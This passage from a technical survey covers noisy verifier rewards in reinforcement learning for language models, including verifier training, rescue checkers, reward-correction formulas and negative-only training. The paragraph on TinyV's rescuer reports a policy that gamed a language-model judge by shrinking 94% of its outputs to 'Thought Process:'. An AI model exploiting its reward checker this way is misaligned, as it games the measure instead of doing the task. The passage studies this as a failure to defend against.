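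Their remedy, PRISM, trains a verifier on pairs of candidate next steps, one right and one wrong, that continue the same partial solution. It lowered the share of wrong steps accepted on PRMBench from 69% to 47%. Human labels supplied about 26,000 pairs, which PRISM expanded to about 220,000 by using a later step of the same solution as the wrong candidate. In the notebook problem, 3 × 4 = 12 would be the right opening step and 12 + 6 = 18 the wrong one. The second equation is true but comes too early, so a verifier trained this way may give low scores to a capable policy that skips obvious steps.

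The patterned errors in Egashira and colleagues' experiments support the view that wrongful acceptances do more harm than wrongful rejections, as does the result at $J = 0.3$ in Rad and colleagues' runs. But the result at $J = 0.3$ may only reflect a weak policy. By the formula $J/\sigma$, at the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the signal is 2.3 times as strong with 70% rejections as with 70% acceptances, but above 50% accuracy it is stronger with acceptances. At a noise rate of 50%, the OLMo policy, which ended above 90% on clean rewards, lost 13 points to random rejections and only 6 to random acceptances. The Qwen policy lost slightly more to acceptances, so the formula does not fully explain the results.

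A more serious objection is that wrongful rejections are not spread evenly across problems. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, they reached 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem 5% of the time and samples eight answers. It has a 34% chance of producing at least one correct answer, but if half of correct answers are rejected, its chance of being rewarded for one falls to 18%. The policy loses nearly half its useful updates on the problems from which it has most to learn. Within any fixed budget, "slower exploration" then means that the policy never learns to solve some of these problems. However, the 49% comes from a fixed set of outputs, and nobody has measured how it changes during training.

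Whether false acceptances or false rejections do more harm can depend on the verifier. The most dangerous error in these experiments is a false acceptance that the policy can trigger at will. Where no such trigger exists, a verifier that rejects most correct answers to hard problems may do more harm than one that occasionally accepts a wrong answer.

### Rescuing rejected answers

*TinyV* found that 38.5% of the answers a rule-based checker rejected were correct, and it also measured how these wrongful rejections affected training. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models on 5,000 mathematics problems chosen because the checker had rejected correct answers to them. Early in one run, the checker found no correct answer among the eight samples for 50% of the problems, whereas language-model judges found none for only 35%. The policy therefore missed a chance to learn from 15% of the problems.

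Their remedy is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that re-examines each rejected answer and can overrule the checker. It added 6% to the training cost.

| Policy and reward | Hard-to-verify problems | MATH | AMC | Olympiad problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, checker alone | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with rescue | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
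| Qwen2.5 Math 7B, checker alone | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B, with rescue | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

Most of the gain comes from the first column, a benchmark that the same team built from problems whose answers are hard to check. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain is 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. Giving credit for correct answers that the checker had rejected evidently helps a policy on the kinds of problem where those rejections occurred. There is little evidence of a general improvement, and the training problems were selected to expose the checker's errors.

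A second checker (the rescuer) that reviews only rejected answers can only add acceptances, some of them mistaken. Suppose the first checker rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, and the rescuer recovers 80% of the rejected correct answers but also passes 5% of the wrong ones. If the policy is right 20% of the time, the rescuer adds 16 correct acceptances and 40 wrong ones per 1,000 answers. $J$ still rises from 0.90 to 0.93, so learning should speed up if errors are random. But the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 100% to 83%, which becomes the ceiling for best-of-N selection. If the rescuer passed 10% of wrong answers, $J$ would fall too.

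The added errors may also follow a pattern, since a language model made them. Gupta and Joshi note that *TinyV* does not report how often its rescuer accepts wrong answers. They describe other runs in which a policy learned to exploit a language-model judge, including one where 94% of outputs shrank to the phrase "Thought Process:". A developer who rechecks only the training labels marked 0 could introduce similar errors. Rechecking a sample of the labels marked 1 as well would show whether the repair is creating false positives.

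### Correcting the reward for known error rates

A developer who knows the error rates can instead correct the rewards on average, much as loss correction does for labels. Gupta and Joshi summarise two such methods by Xin-Qiang Cai and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built RARO. The backward correction needs both rates. In its standard form it replaces each reward with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

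If the verifier rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, the formula gives each accepted answer a reward of 1.5 and each rejected answer −0.17. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 1, and wrong answers 0. Like loss correction, the formula magnifies chance variation as $J$ shrinks.

This correction only shifts and stretches the rewards, so the method has to apply it after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise undo it. Egashira and colleagues say the effect amounts to a change of learning rate, which suggests that some developers could get the same benefit by raising the learning rate.

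The forward correction needs only the rate of wrongful rejection, $\rho^-$, which it uses to reweight the updates so that their average points in the right direction. One suitable weighting gives accepted answers $\rho^-$ and rejected ones $-(1-\rho^-)$. With the rates above, these weights are 0.3 and −0.7. A correct answer, which the verifier accepts 70% of the time, then gets an average weight of zero, and a wrong one gets −0.6, so on average training pushes down only the wrong answers. Cai's team estimated $\rho^-$ during training by sending about 10% of the verifier's rejections to a small second verifier.

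When the experimenters made the checker reject answers by format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Both methods assume one error rate for all correct answers and one for all wrong answers. Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction failed on reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, even when they gave it the true error rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either method in cases where the policy can trigger an acceptance.

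### When rejections are the reliable labels

Some verifiers are more reliable when they reject an answer than when they accept one. A program that fails a valid unit test is certainly wrong, while one that passes a few public tests may still contain a bug. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, using answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Every program that failed the public tests was wrong, but so were between 21% and 65% of those that passed, depending on the benchmark. When the model checked its own olympiad answers for errors, 96% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but it rejected only about one in eight of the wrong answers.

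Their method, NOPO, treats accepted answers as unlabeled and trains only on rejected ones. For a rejected answer $y$ to question $x$, the loss is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference model and $\beta$ a constant. Its slope flattens once the policy gives the answer a much lower probability than the reference does, so training stops pushing. Lowering the probability of one wrong answer may just raise that of another. NOPO therefore multiplies the loss by the share of accepted answers in the group. If the verifier rejects all 16, the weight is zero and the policy does not change.

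The table shows the share of CodeContests programming problems that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Attempts | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO was much better with a single attempt. NOPO kept a wider range of solutions and solved more problems over many attempts. To benefit from that, a user needs a verifier that can pick the correct program out of hundreds, and the public tests used in training are too weak to do this.

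Labelling weak-model outputs as wrong does the opposite, making the 1s trustworthy and the 0s doubtful. In the earlier example, where experts write multiplications and the weak model prefers repeated addition, the trained verifier rejects 750 additions, of which 500 are correct. Two-thirds of the rejections NOPO learns from would then be mistaken.

### From noisy rewards to noisy training labels

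A well-fitted verifier averages out random errors in its training labels, so they do not become random errors in rewards. In the running example, it scores a plainly correct step at 0.625 and a plainly wrong one near 0. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so using these scores as rewards gives exactly the same advantages as using 1 and 0. Randomly flipping 37.5% of correct rewards to 0 would have weakened the signal. The flipping experiments therefore overstate the harm from random label errors if the developer uses the scores themselves. If the developer instead applies a cutoff of 0.5, with 5,000 weak-model steps, the verifier rejects everything and the policy learns nothing.

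Patterned label errors do carry over, and they can be worse than the patterned rejections in the experiments. Egashira and colleagues' format rules rejected correct answers without accepting wrong ones, whereas a verifier that has learned to judge by form also accepts wrong ones. In the example with two forms, it accepts multiplications and rejects additions. Among the weak model's steps, it accepts 100 of the 600 correct ones and 150 of the 400 wrong ones, so $J = 0.17 - 0.38 = -0.21$. A policy trained against this verifier would switch to multiplication, which the policy gets right 40% of the time, so its accuracy would fall from 60% towards 40%. The decline would stop there because the verifier scores all multiplications alike.

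If the completer rarely solves hard problems, a verifier trained on its Monte Carlo labels instead learns to reject correct steps in those problems, whatever their style. The policy then has no accepted style to switch to, as when the verifier rejects a whole domain, and is likely to stop improving on those problems.

Policies in the experiments avoided patterned rejections by changing style, which worked because the verifier stayed fixed. Developers who label by source often retrain the verifier on the policy's latest outputs, as in adversarial imitation, where discriminators came to reject successful attempts. They then label outputs in the policy's new style 0 as well, so the policy can avoid rejection only by becoming indistinguishable from the expert.
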